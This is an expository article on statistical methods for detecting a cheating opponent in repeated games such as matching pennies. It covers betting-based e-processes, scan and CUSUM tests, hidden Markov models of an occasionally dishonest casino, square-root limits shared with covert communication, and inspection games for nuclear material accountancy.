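The learner can avoid choosing a single bet size by dividing the initial unit among several accounts, each with its own bet size, and adding up their wealth. Every account is a fair gamble under honest play, so the total is too, and the threshold stays at 20. Take five accounts of 0.2 units each, with bet sizes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the opponent cheats at 10%, the third account reaches 20 on its own once it has multiplied its money by 100, compared with 20 if it had held the whole unit. This takes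 ln 100/0.0050, or about 920 rounds, and the other accounts can only make the accusation come sooner.

| Cheating rate | Fixed-length test, rate known | One-sided Wald test, rate known (average) | Five accounts, rate unknown (average, at most about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 270 | 150 | 230 |
| 0.10 | 1,080 | 600 | 920 |
| 0.05 | 4,330 | 2,400 | 3,680 |
| 0.02 | 27,100 | 15,000 | 23,000 |

On average, the learner with five accounts needs fewer rounds than the fixed-length test, even though the test uses the cheating rate and the learner doesn't. A cheating rate between the listed ones slows growth only slightly. Against a 7% cheater, the account that bets 0.05 grows about 8% more slowly than the ideal one.

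An opponent who cheats less than 1% of the time would escape, because even the smallest bet is then too large. The learner can add accounts with smaller and smaller bets, but each one takes a share of the initial money. Agrawal and colleagues prove that some extra delay is unavoidable for a test that must eventually catch every cheating rate, however low. The expected number of rounds grows at least as fast as (1/KL) · ln ln(1/KL) along some sequence of rates approaching zero. The extra factor, ln ln(1/KL), is small. It is 1.7 for a cheating rate of 10% and 2.7 for 0.1%.

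The gambler can also learn the bet size from the earlier rounds. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses a rule of this kind with a guarantee that holds for every possible record. If losses exceed wins by a share s of the n rounds, the wealth is at least

(1/n) · exp(n s²/(4(1 + s))).

With s = 0.1, this reaches 20 after about 5,100 rounds. That is many more than the 920 above, but the order of the wins and losses doesn't affect it.

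### A test for departures from equilibrium

In many games the learner doesn't know what an honest opponent's results should look like, but can work out how much more or less each player would have earned with a different move. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) build an e-process from these differences in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*.

Their null hypothesis is that the players are at a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The alternative is that some player could gain at least η per round by always playing one particular action. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and they require a positive η because the time a test needs to react grows without limit as the possible gain shrinks toward zero.

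For each player and each alternative action, they compute a regret score in every round:

X = payoff received − payoff that the alternative action would have earned,

with the other players' moves left as they were. At equilibrium the average of X is zero or more, so a gambler whose wealth is multiplied by 1 − λX in each round can't expect a profit. If the alternative action would have been better, X is negative on average and the wealth tends to grow. Because η is unknown, Gauthier and colleagues spread the initial money evenly over all bet sizes from 0 to 1.

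This gives one e-process for every action of every player. The monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches b, the total number of actions divided by α. By Ville's inequality, each process causes a false alarm with probability at most 1/b, so the probability that any of them does is at most α.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that the process for a profitable alternative reaches b after an expected number of rounds of at most

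12(ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2))/η².

An opponent in matching pennies might peek at the learner's coin in one round out of ten, force a loss in those rounds, and otherwise play heads and tails equally. The learner then wins 45% of the rounds. The opponent's pennies still show heads half the time, so "always heads" would have won 50% against the same pennies. The gain is η = 0.05, half the cheating rate. This gain is hypothetical, since a peeking opponent would respond if the learner really switched to heads. The two players have four actions between them, so for α = 5% the threshold b is 80. The bound is then 12 × 9.17/0.0025, or about 44,000 rounds.

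The test can also raise an alarm when the opponent has broken no rule. Suppose an honest opponent plays heads 60% of the time. The learner's fair coin wins half the rounds, but always playing heads would win 60%, so the test eventually raises an alarm. A learner with a private coin is therefore better off betting directly on wins and losses.

### Why the bound is so much higher than Wald's figure

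The bound of 44,000 rounds is about 74 times the 598 rounds for the one-sided Wald test. Four parts of the argument account for the difference.

The equilibrium test requires about three times as much evidence as Wald's test, which needs ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Monitoring four actions raises this to ln 80, or 4.4 nats. The proof adds another 4.4 because η is unknown, and 0.4 for overshoot, for a total of 9.2.

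The regret score then leaves out half the rounds. When the learner's coin showed heads, "always heads" would have earned the same payoff, so X is zero. The best bet on this score therefore gains only 0.0025 nats per round, half as much as a bet on wins and losses.

Another factor of three arises because the proof counts only the money on bets between η/4 and η/2, or 0.0125 to 0.025, while the best bet size for this score is 0.1. The bets it counts gain about 0.00085 nats per round.

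Finally, the proof has to cover every game with payoffs between 0 and 1, so it replaces the actual growth of those bets with a worst-case minimum of η²/12, or 0.00021. This loses a further factor of four.

The last two factors concern the proof, not the test, which also has money on the better bets. The process for one alternative action should reach 80 after about 3,000 rounds, based on the average growth of its wealth. Gauthier and colleagues also prove a bound for a monitor who knows η and sets the bet size accordingly. Here that bound is about 16,000 rounds.

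### What happened in simulated games

Gauthier and colleagues measured detection times in a game with two players and two actions each. With η = 0.05, a threshold of 80 and a fixed bet size of 0.1, detection took about 911 rounds on average, compared with the general bound of 44,000 for the same η and threshold. But detection is easier in their game than in matching pennies. The telling score was zero in nine rounds out of ten and never reached −1 or 1, so the wealth varied much less by chance.

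False alarms stayed below the permitted rate in all twelve settings tested. With a permitted rate of 20%, 1% of 300 equilibrium games caused an alarm at a bet size of 0.05, and 15.3% did at 0.4. The bet size η is best against the worst possible distribution of scores, but these scores were far from the worst case, and detection times for deviations kept falling as the bet size rose to 0.4.

In a larger experiment, 20 players played rock-paper-scissors. Fifteen chose evenly among the three moves, and five played rock 60% of the time. The standard test took 2,025 rounds on average. A version that controls the false discovery rate took 1,248, because it can raise an alarm when several scores are moderately high. When Gauthier and colleagues used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious of the 60 player–action pairs and tested only those, the averages fell to 1,438 and 802.

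Most of the alarms in this experiment flagged the fifteen players who chose evenly. In a population that plays too much rock, those players would have gained by switching to paper, and the test detects such missed gains. Anyone who took an alarm as an accusation would usually have blamed the wrong player.

In two further experiments, the monitor knew the correct strategy and used likelihood ratios. In a small soccer game on a grid, the attacker mixed an equilibrium strategy with a timid one, and the share of timid play, ε, ranged from 5% to 50%. The detection times followed 1/ε². Gauthier and colleagues fitted the theoretical curve to the result at 50%, so the experiment confirms the exponent but not the constant. In a chase game, the monitor didn't know ε and averaged over five candidate values, and the detection times again followed 1/ε².

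One of the chase games also shows why the learner should act on the first crossing. The score was 30 after eight moves, above the threshold of 20, but fell to 4.5 two moves later. The fall doesn't invalidate the alarm, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold.

### The assumption behind the detection times

All the expected detection times above assume that the opponent's cheating follows the same distribution in every round. Wald's identity requires this because it multiplies the number of rounds by a single average. Agrawal and colleagues name the assumption of independent draws from one distribution as a main limitation of their results, and Gauthier and colleagues make the same assumption for repeated games like matching pennies. In Kazari and colleagues' work, the attacker may choose when to start but must then keep to one distribution.

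The limit on false alarms in matching pennies and the wealth guarantee for every record both hold without this assumption. The expected waits depend on it, and an opponent who alternates between honest and dishonest play can make them much longer.

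## Opponents who alternate honest and dishonest play

An opponent who cheats in bursts can leave the same number of wins and losses as one who cheats steadily, but in a different order. Suppose the opponent forces 20 losses in 1,000 rounds of matching pennies and plays the other 980 rounds honestly. Whether the forced losses are scattered or consecutive, the learner wins 490 rounds on average instead of 500. The standard deviation is 15.8 wins, so the drop is only about 0.6 standard deviations, and a learner who only counts wins will hardly ever notice it. But if the forced losses are consecutive, the record contains at least 20 losses in a row, which happens in only about one in 2,100 honest 1,000-round games.

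### Long losing streaks

The probability of such a streak somewhere in 1,000 rounds is about one in 2,100. Any particular 20 consecutive rounds are all losses with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A streak of 20 has 981 possible starting points, but many of these overlap, since a streak of 21 contains two streaks of 20. Counting only streaks that begin just after a win removes the overlap and halves the number, so the probability is about 981/2 divided by 1,048,576.

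A *run test* flags the opponent as a cheater when the longest losing streak reaches a cutoff. For 1,000 rounds, a cutoff of 14 gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. Keeping that rate requires raising the cutoff by only one each time the number of rounds doubles, so the cutoff for a million rounds is 24. Honest losses just before or after a burst of forced losses can lengthen the streak, so a burst of 12 reaches the cutoff of 14 about half the time.

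The opponent can defeat the run test by letting the learner win now and then. If the opponent forces half the rounds in a burst of 100, the learner loses 75% of them. The longest losing streak is then typically about 11 rounds, and the test misses the burst about two times in three.

### Scanning every stretch of the record

A *scan test* allows for wins inside the burst. It scores each loss as +1 and each win as −1, so the total over m honest rounds averages zero and has a standard deviation of √m. If the opponent forces a share s of the rounds in an m-round burst, called the burst's *strength*, the total averages ms, which is s√m standard deviations above the honest average.

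The learner computes (losses − wins)/√m for every stretch of consecutive rounds, where m is the stretch's length, and keeps the largest value. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) derives this statistic from the likelihood ratio. For normally distributed scores, the log-likelihood ratio for a shift in a known stretch is half the square of the standardised total. A learner who doesn't know where the stretch lies takes the maximum over all stretches.

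In a record of n honest rounds, the largest value is close to √(2 ln n), the threshold used in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011). A burst stands out when s√m is larger than this, or

m s² > 2 ln n.

For the scan to find a burst, the burst's length m times its squared strength s² must exceed twice the natural logarithm of the number of places searched. For 1,000 rounds, this threshold is 13.8. The burst of 100 rounds with s = 0.5 has m s² = 25, so the scan will usually find it, although it shifts the total number of wins by only 1.6 standard deviations. A burst with s = 1 need last only a small multiple of ln n rounds, where n is the total number of rounds. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied windows of this length, as *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Scan Statistic for Empirical Distributions* (2019) recounts.

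The learner can detect weaker bursts by using a lower cutoff for longer stretches. A record of 10,000 rounds contains 10,000 separate stretches of one round but only 100 separate stretches of 100 rounds, so a high score is less likely to arise by chance at the longer length. For bursts of about √n rounds, *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) shows that cutoffs that depend on length reduce the required m s² from 2 ln n to ln n. For a burst of 100 rounds in a record of 10,000, this lowers the minimum detectable strength from about 0.43 to about 0.30.

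These conditions describe very long records, and the same paper warns against using them to choose a cutoff. It proves that, for very short bursts, adding any constant to the cutoff leaves the theoretical condition unchanged. But in practice, with 1,000 rounds, a burst of a given strength must last 60% longer to exceed a cutoff of 4.7 than one of 3.7. A learner can find a reliable cutoff by simulating honest games.

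A fixed number of forced losses is harder to detect by scanning when the opponent spreads them out. If the opponent forces K losses within a stretch of m rounds, the excess is K/√m standard deviations, which is smallest when m is the whole record. Bunching the forced losses can never hide them from a learner who both counts and scans.

### CUSUM and the moment when cheating starts

In a live game, the one-sided Wald test can be very slow to detect the start of cheating. If it is set to detect 10% cheating, each honest round lowers the total evidence by an average of 0.005 nats, so 5,000 honest rounds bring the total to about −25. If the opponent then starts to force 10% of the rounds, the test needs another 5,600 rounds on average, most of them to bring the total back to zero.

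The *CUSUM* test (for "cumulative sum") avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + evidence from round n).

In CUSUM, each round counts for as much evidence as in the Wald test, and the learner accuses when the score reaches a cutoff. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) explains that this score is the largest total you get by adding up the evidence from each possible starting round to the present, so CUSUM is in effect a scan over the stretches of play that end now.

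If the learner resets the score and the game never ends, an honest opponent will eventually have a bad enough streak to trigger the alarm, so the learner can't limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm. Instead, the learner sets γ, the average number of honest rounds before a false alarm.

The statistician Gary Lorden proposed a demanding measure of delay. It takes the average number of rounds from the start of cheating to the alarm, then assumes the starting round and the earlier record that make this average longest. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) contrasts it with a milder measure by Moshe Pollak that averages over the earlier records. Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

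ln γ / KL,

and that CUSUM attains this, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ.

With γ = 100,000 and 10% cheating, the formula gives a delay of 2,300 rounds. This is far too high, because the formula keeps only the term that dominates as γ grows without limit. Treating the score as a continuous random walk gives a delay of about (ln(γ · KL) − 1)/KL, or 1,040 rounds. Over 5,000 honest rounds, this CUSUM has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, similar to the Wald test's lifetime limit, but it then detects cheating more than five times as fast. CUSUM is slowest to detect cheating when the earlier rounds have left its score at zero, so an opponent gains nothing more by playing honestly for longer.

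Lorden also covered cheating of unknown strength. The learner starts a new one-sided test in every round and accuses as soon as any test crosses its threshold. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ, and the detection delay is still about ln γ/KL, with KL calculated at the actual strength of the cheating.

### Bursts that end before the alarm

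Lorden's bound assumes that the opponent never stops cheating once they start. Suppose instead that the opponent forces 10% of the rounds for 200 rounds and then plays honestly. The CUSUM score rises by about 1 nat on average, which is well below the cutoff of about 6 for γ = 100,000, and the honest play then brings it back down. The opponent can repeat this many times before an alarm becomes likely.

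A score designed for weak cheating also reacts slowly to strong cheating. Twenty forced losses in a row add only 1.9 nats to the score above. A second CUSUM designed for 90% cheating would gain 0.64 nats per loss, or 12.8 over the same 20 losses. A learner who expects bursts of cheating should therefore run several scores at once.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, argue that average delay is often the wrong measure for changes that end. If an alarm is useless after a certain time, a late alarm is a miss. They propose maximising the probability of an alarm within a fixed window while limiting the probability of a false alarm in the next m honest rounds, given that none has occurred yet.

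This limit on false alarms is stricter than a limit on the average wait for one. A rule that raises no alarms for 100,000 rounds and then flags every opponent has an average wait above 100,000 rounds, but its false alarms all happen at once. Conversely, Sokolov and colleagues prove that if the probability of a false alarm in any m rounds is at most α, the average wait is at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. For α = 5% and m = 200, that is 3,801 rounds.

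CUSUM and two alternatives can be derived from the same maximum-likelihood principle. A *window-limited CUSUM* considers only bursts of cheating that began within the last L rounds, and a *finite moving average* adds up the evidence from exactly the last L rounds. In matching pennies, the moving average amounts to counting recent losses, so the learner must guess how long a burst lasts but not how strong it is. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) gives a strictly optimal rule, but only if a burst has the same chance of ending after every round.

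### The occasionally dishonest casino

That assumption also underlies the standard textbook model of intermittent cheating, in which a casino uses a fair die most of the time but sometimes switches to a loaded one, and the player sees only the rolls. Himmelmann's *Example application for Hidden Markov Models* credits the example to a textbook by Richard Durbin and co-authors. The fair die shows each number with probability 1/6. The loaded die shows a six with probability 1/2 and each other number with probability 1/10. This is equivalent to rolling a fair die and turning it to six in 40% of rolls, so the loaded die's strength is s = 0.4.

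In the University of Central Florida's version (*HMM intro*), the casino switches dice with probability 0.05 after each roll, in either direction, so each die stays in use for 20 rolls on average. The sequence of dice is a *Markov chain*, meaning the next die depends only on the current one. Because the player can't see which die is in use, the model is a *hidden Markov model*.

To test for cheating, the player needs the probability of the observed rolls under this model. The lecture includes a sample of 67 rolls, which could have come from any of 2⁶⁷ sequences of dice. Adding them up one by one is impossible, but a recursion gives the same total with a few multiplications per roll. Let F(t) be the probability of the first t rolls together with the fair die being in use at roll t, and L(t) the same for the loaded die. Then

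F(t) = P(roll t | fair) · (0.95 · F(t − 1) + 0.05 · L(t − 1))

L(t) = P(roll t | loaded) · (0.05 · F(t − 1) + 0.95 · L(t − 1)),

and F + L after the last roll is the probability of the whole record.

The 67 rolls contain 24 sixes, when a fair die would give about 11. If either die is equally likely to come first, the recursion shows that the record is about 3,700 times as probable under the casino model as under a fair die. If the casino instead chose between the dice afresh for each roll, the order of the rolls would carry no information and the ratio would be about 1,140. Accounting for the clustering of the sixes therefore roughly triples the ratio. The ratio under the casino model is also an e-process, and it first passes 20 at roll 27.

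*Decoding* means working out which rolls came from the loaded die. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of dice by a similar recursion that keeps the larger of two terms instead of adding them. In this example, that sequence uses the loaded die from roll 7 to roll 46. But its probability is less than 1%, because many other sequences are almost as probable. For example, a sequence that switches to the loaded die at roll 22 instead of roll 7 is two-thirds as probable.

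The player learns more from the probability for each roll, which combines the forward recursion with a matching one that runs backward from the end:

| Roll | Probability that the loaded die was in use |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 30 | 99% |
| 40 | 96% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 57 | 8% |

Roll 10 probably came from the fair die, although the most probable sequence puts it in the loaded stretch. Even when the player is sure that the loaded die was in use, there is only an 80% chance that a six was forced, since the loaded die sometimes shows a six by luck.

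### Separating how often from how strongly the opponent cheats

All these figures depend on knowing the casino's habits. The *Dishonest Casino Example* in the documentation for hmmlearn, a software library, instead estimates when the casino used the loaded die, how often it switched, and how loaded the die was.

We can't answer these questions from counts alone. In the casino model, a third of all rolls are sixes in the long run. The share would be the same if the casino used a die that always lands on six for a fifth of the rolls and a fair die for the rest. In matching pennies, if the opponent spends a share u of the rounds in dishonest stretches of strength s, the cheating rate is ε = us, and we can learn only this product from the overall loss rate.

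The order of the rounds can separate the two. Let p be the probability of switching from honest to dishonest play after a round and q the probability of switching back, and write ρ = 1 − p − q. If ρ is positive, the current kind of play tends to last. With the scores of +1 and −1 from before, the average score is ε, and the covariances between scores one round apart and two rounds apart are

c₁ = s²u(1 − u)ρ and c₂ = s²u(1 − u)ρ².

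Dividing c₂ by c₁ gives ρ. Next, v = c₁²/c₂ equals s²u(1 − u), and since ε = us,

u = ε²/(ε² + v) and s = ε/u.

An opponent who cheats half the time at strength 0.4 forces 20% of the rounds, as does one who cheats a quarter of the time at strength 0.8. The learner loses 60% of the rounds against either. But with ρ = 0.9 for both, c₁ is 0.036 for the first opponent and 0.108 for the second, because stronger bursts make losses cluster more.

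This calculation uses only groups of three consecutive rounds, together with the known honest law. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove a general result that doesn't require the honest law. Suppose the opponent has r kinds of play and each round has κ possible outcomes. The distribution of 2k + 1 consecutive rounds determines all the parameters, for almost every choice of parameters, if

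C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where C is the binomial coefficient. With two kinds of play and two outcomes, k = 1 is enough, which again means three rounds. An opponent with four kinds of play requires seven. For rolls of a die, three consecutive rolls are enough for up to six kinds of play.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows r, that the switching follows a Markov chain that has settled into its long-run frequencies, and that each outcome depends only on the current kind of play. The result also holds only up to a relabelling, because the learner can't tell from the data which kind of play is honest and has to recognise it from the honest law.

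The phrase "almost every" leaves out some exceptional parameter values. Allman and colleagues cite earlier conditions by Ted Petrie that rule out these exceptions. One condition is that the matrix of switching probabilities must be invertible, which for two kinds of play means that p + q must not equal 1. When p + q = 1, the opponent decides afresh in every round, so the rounds are independent and c₁ and c₂ are both zero. Allman and colleagues argue that analysts are unlikely to meet the exceptional values in practice. This argument is reasonable for data from nature, but an opponent who understands the theorem can choose exceptional values on purpose.

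Parameters near the exceptions are hard to estimate too. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, study two kinds of play and identify three ways in which the record comes close to a series of independent draws: the opponent almost never leaves one kind of play, the opponent switches almost at random, or the two kinds of play produce nearly the same outcomes. If c is the smaller switching probability and g is the distance between the two outcome distributions, the number of rounds must be large compared with

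1/(c²ρ⁴g⁶).

Halving g multiplies the number of rounds required by 64. Halving the strength of the cheating only quadruples the number of rounds for a learner who counts losses to detect whether somebody cheats. Abraham and colleagues assume that neither outcome distribution is known, so a learner who knows the honest distribution may need fewer rounds.

### An honest history as cover

The casino switches dice without looking at the rolls, but an opponent who knows that the learner is testing can time the cheating to avoid detection. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an endlessly repeated game. The players agree on a mixed strategy, meaning fixed probabilities for each move, but see only one another's actual moves. Each player tests whether the others are following the agreement. When a test raises an alarm, everyone switches permanently to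 a punishment that leaves them worse off than cooperation would. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over years and impose sanctions when natural variation is unlikely to explain the changes.

Their *anytime test* is an e-process that learns the opponent's habits along the way. In each round it multiplies the score by

estimated probability of the observed move / agreed probability of that move,

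where the estimate comes from the frequencies in all earlier rounds. The lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most α. If the opponent deviates from the agreed probabilities by a total variation distance of at least d, the expected number of rounds until the alarm is at most

10 ln(1/α)/d² + C(1 + |ln w|)/d⁵,

where w is the smallest probability that the agreement gives any move and C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. For small d the second term dominates, so the bound grows much faster than the 1/d² of the tests for a known cheating rate.

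The bound covers only *stationary* deviations, in which the opponent uses the same wrong probabilities in every round. Capitaine and colleagues explain that without some such restriction, no test can reliably detect every possible deviation. They also point out that the anytime test uses the whole record, so a long honest history can protect a player who starts cheating later.

A calculation shows how much protection this gives. A peeking opponent can show heads half the time and pass a test of moves, so the learner in matching pennies should apply the test to wins and losses. With the paper's estimates, the score after n rounds with k losses is exactly 2ⁿ/((n + 1) · C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. Suppose the opponent plays honestly until the record has equal wins and losses, then forces every round, and the learner accuses at a score of 20:

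| Honest rounds beforehand | Consecutive forced losses until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 119 |
| 10,000 | about 390 |

After 10,000 honest rounds, the opponent can take about 390 stakes in a row before the test raises an alarm. A run test would have raised one much earlier. But because the score depends only on the number of wins and losses, the player's losses can't exceed wins by more than about 390 after 10,000 rounds without an alarm, regardless of when the opponent cheats. This limit grows only slightly faster than √n, so an opponent who avoids an alarm must gain less per round on average as the game goes on.

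### Testing in separate batches

Capitaine and colleagues deal with deviations of every kind by dividing the game into batches of L rounds and testing each batch separately. The learner compares the frequency of each move in the batch with its agreed probability, adds up the absolute differences, and raises an alarm if the sum is at least δ. Each test ignores earlier batches, so honest play in those batches can't hide later cheating.

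They prove a limit on the opponent's gain instead of a limit on the detection time. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. As long as a batch raises no alarm, no sequence of moves, however cleverly timed, can bring the opponent an average gain per round of more than

δ + 3(1 − β^L).

The δ is there because the opponent can shift the frequencies by almost δ without being detected. The other term covers an opponent who keeps the frequencies correct but makes the most profitable moves early in the batch, when payoffs are worth more.

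With K possible moves and N players, the probability of a false alarm in a batch is at most 2KN · exp(−2Lδ²/K²). Longer batches make false alarms rarer but give the opponent more time before each check. Unlike the anytime test, the batch test has no lifetime limit on false alarms. If the agreed strategies involve chance and δ is not too large, every batch has some chance of a false alarm, and Capitaine and colleagues prove that one is certain to happen eventually.

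With two players and two moves, the recommended settings require batches of about 1.1 million rounds to keep the gain from any deviation below 0.1. The chance of a false alarm is then below three in a billion per batch, but the players must be patient enough to care almost as much about the end of a batch as about its beginning.

A learner who accepts weaker guarantees can use shorter batches. With L = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the learner accuses if a batch contains 550 or more losses, or 450 or fewer. An honest opponent triggers this about once in 570 batches. A cheater can win at most 98 stakes more than the learner in each batch without triggering an alarm, no matter how long the cheater has played honestly. But the cheater can win that much in every batch, which comes to 980 stakes over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 390 under the anytime test.

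## Opponents who give back wins and plan against the test

An opponent who knows which statistic the learner watches can force some rounds in the learner's favour to keep that statistic consistent with fair play. When every round has the same stake, this *compensation* gains the opponent nothing, because the learner's win rate returns to 50% only when forced wins are as common as forced losses, and the forced wins then cancel the opponent's profit.

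### Returning small wins and taking large ones

Compensation can pay when some rounds are worth more than others. Suppose a coin toss sets the stake of each round at 1 or 10, and both players know the stake before they play. The opponent forces 10% of the small rounds in the learner's favour and 10% of the large rounds against the learner. The learner then wins 55% of the small rounds, 45% of the large ones and 50% overall, with an average result per round of

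½ · 0.10 · 1 − ½ · 0.10 · 10 = 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45.

The returned wins cost the opponent only a tenth of what the forced losses bring in.

A learner who records wins and losses but not stakes can never detect this kind of cheating. The chance of winning each round is 1/2 whatever happened before, so the record has exactly the same distribution as in honest play. Looking for streaks or bursts therefore doesn't help.

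The learner's net winnings do reveal the cheating. Under honest play, the result of a round has a standard deviation of √((1² + 10²)/2), or 7.11. To hold both error rates to 5%, the learner again needs a gap of 3.29 standard deviations, which takes (3.29 × 7.11/0.45)², or about 2,700 rounds. By then the learner has lost about 1,200 units.

Sorting the rounds by stake is faster. The learner counts small wins and large losses together. These make up half of all rounds under honest play and 55% against this opponent, so the test is the same as for an ordinary 10% cheater and takes about 1,080 rounds.

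| What the learner watches | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Wins, whatever the stake | no number is enough |
| Net winnings | about 2,700 |
| Results of the large rounds only | about 2,160 |
| Difference between the win rates at the two stakes, in either direction | about 1,300 |
| Small wins plus large losses | about 1,080 |

The learner does better by ignoring the small rounds than by including them in the net winnings, because the returned wins offset part of the loss. The fastest test requires the learner to guess the opponent's scheme. Comparing the two win rates doesn't require this guess and takes only about 220 more rounds.

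An opponent with a steady scheme can't make a profit and also keep the win rate honest at every stake. If w(s) is the learner's win rate at stake s, the opponent's average profit per round is

Σ (share of rounds at stake s) · s · (1 − 2w(s)),

which is zero when every w(s) is 1/2. The opponent also has to know the stake before deciding whether to force the round, which is why random stakes can serve as a remedy. Sorting by stake fails when the true value of a round is not written down, as in sumo, where one win can matter far more to one wrestler than to the other and the favour can be returned later.

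### The square-root limit

Even a learner who uses the best possible test will miss a small enough amount of cheating. A test's *power*, 1 − β, exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the honest and dishonest records, which Pinsker's inequality limits to about ε√n/2 for forced losses scattered at random over n rounds. An opponent who wants to keep every test's power within δ of its false-alarm rate can therefore choose ε so that ε√n/2 = δ. The expected number of forced rounds is then

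nε = 2δ√n.

With δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 20 forced rounds. Pinsker's inequality is slightly pessimistic for the opponent here. The actual distance is 0.08, and it reaches 0.1 at about 25 forced rounds. The learner's chance of catching the opponent rises quickly beyond that:

| Forced losses in 10,000 rounds | Chance of detection with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 26% |
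| 200 | 64% |
| 329 | 95% |

If the record is a hundred times as long, the opponent can hide only ten times as many forced rounds, which is 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. As the record gets longer, the total an opponent can take without much risk grows without limit, but the amount per round shrinks towards zero.

The limit depends on how the opponent cheats. A run test would catch twenty forced losses in a row. If every forced round leaves detectable evidence, the chance of forcing any round must stay below δ. With δ = 0.1, the opponent can force even one round in at most one record out of ten.

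The opponent also needs to know how long the game will last. Otherwise, the opponent has to keep lowering the cheating rate, for example by forcing round t with probability 0.1/√t. This also produces about 20 forced losses in the first 10,000 rounds, but the early rounds now provide more evidence. The upper bound on the distance becomes 0.16 after 10,000 rounds and 0.19 after a million.

Measuring secrecy by an average leaves a loophole. An opponent who plays honestly in nine games out of ten and takes everything in the tenth also keeps the learner's average power within 0.1 of the false-alarm rate, because the learner has nothing to detect in the other nine. But the learner will almost certainly detect the cheating in the tenth game.

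### The same limit in covert communication

Engineers found the same limit for hidden radio messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) study a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without a listener, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Bob and Willie both receive her signal mixed with random noise. Willie must decide whether he hears only noise or noise plus a signal, just as the learner must decide whether losses come from luck alone or from luck plus cheating.

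If the noise has power N and Alice transmits with average power S, Willie's readings have variance N when she is silent and N + S when she transmits. For small S, the KL divergence per reading is about S²/(4N²). It depends on the square of S, as the evidence against a cheater depends on the square of the cheating rate. Over n readings, Pinsker's inequality gives

TV ≤ (S/(2N)) · √(n/2),

so Alice must reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. For a distance of at most 0.1 over 10,000 readings, her signal can have only 0.28% of the power of the noise. At such low power, the amount of information per symbol is proportional to the power, so the length of the whole message grows as √n.

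Bash and colleagues also prove the converse. If Alice tries to send a message whose length grows faster than √n, then as n increases either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob can't decode the message reliably. Alice and Bob need a shared secret, which in the proof is a codebook that Willie has never seen. The cheater likewise has to hide its random choice of rounds from the learner, but it doesn't need to share that secret with anyone because it isn't sending a message.

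An even closer parallel is *steganography*, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. Bash and colleagues report that a sender can safely alter about √n symbols in a file of n symbols. Because the receiver gets the file without noise, those alterations can carry about √n · log n bits.

The square-root limit does not always apply. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (2016) lists cases in which covert communication is impossible, in which the message can grow only as log n, and in which the sender can transmit at a constant rate. The overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives an example of the constant-rate case, in which messages are hidden in the timing of items passing through a queue, given a long enough secret key. The game has similar extremes. A cheater who leaves a mark every time can hide almost nothing, while one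 who returns a win for every forced loss at equal stakes can keep forcing rounds at a constant rate indefinitely but makes no profit.

### A diverter who plans against the inspector

In the stakes example, the opponent followed a fixed scheme, and the learner then chose a test. If each side plans against the other, the problem becomes a game. The best-studied version comes from nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Game theorists have studied such *inspection games* since the disarmament problems of the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* (1995).

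Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, describe how an inspector checks a plant's material accounts. At the end of each period, the inspector adds what came in to the opening inventory, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a measurement of what is there. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. If nobody has taken anything, it averages zero but is rarely exactly zero, because the measurements have errors. A plant operator can hide a theft among those errors.

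Suppose the operator wants to divert a total amount M over n periods, taking mᵢ in period i. The inspector sees the n differences x₁ to xₙ. For simplicity, let their errors be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ. The inspector fixes the false-alarm rate and wants to raise the chance of detection, while the operator wants to lower it.

If the inspector knew the plan, the best test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma would be the likelihood ratio, which amounts to a weighted sum of the differences with weights mᵢ/σᵢ². Diversion moves the average of this sum by

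√(Σ mᵢ²/σᵢ²)

standard deviations. The operator's task is to make this gap as small as possible while the mᵢ still add up to M. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the minimum:

M² = (Σ (mᵢ/σᵢ) · σᵢ)² ≤ (Σ mᵢ²/σᵢ²) · (Σ σᵢ²).

The gap is therefore at least M/√(Σ σᵢ²), and the operator reaches this minimum by making each mᵢ proportional to σᵢ². The operator then takes the most in the periods when the measurements are least certain. If all periods are equally uncertain, the operator takes the same amount in each.

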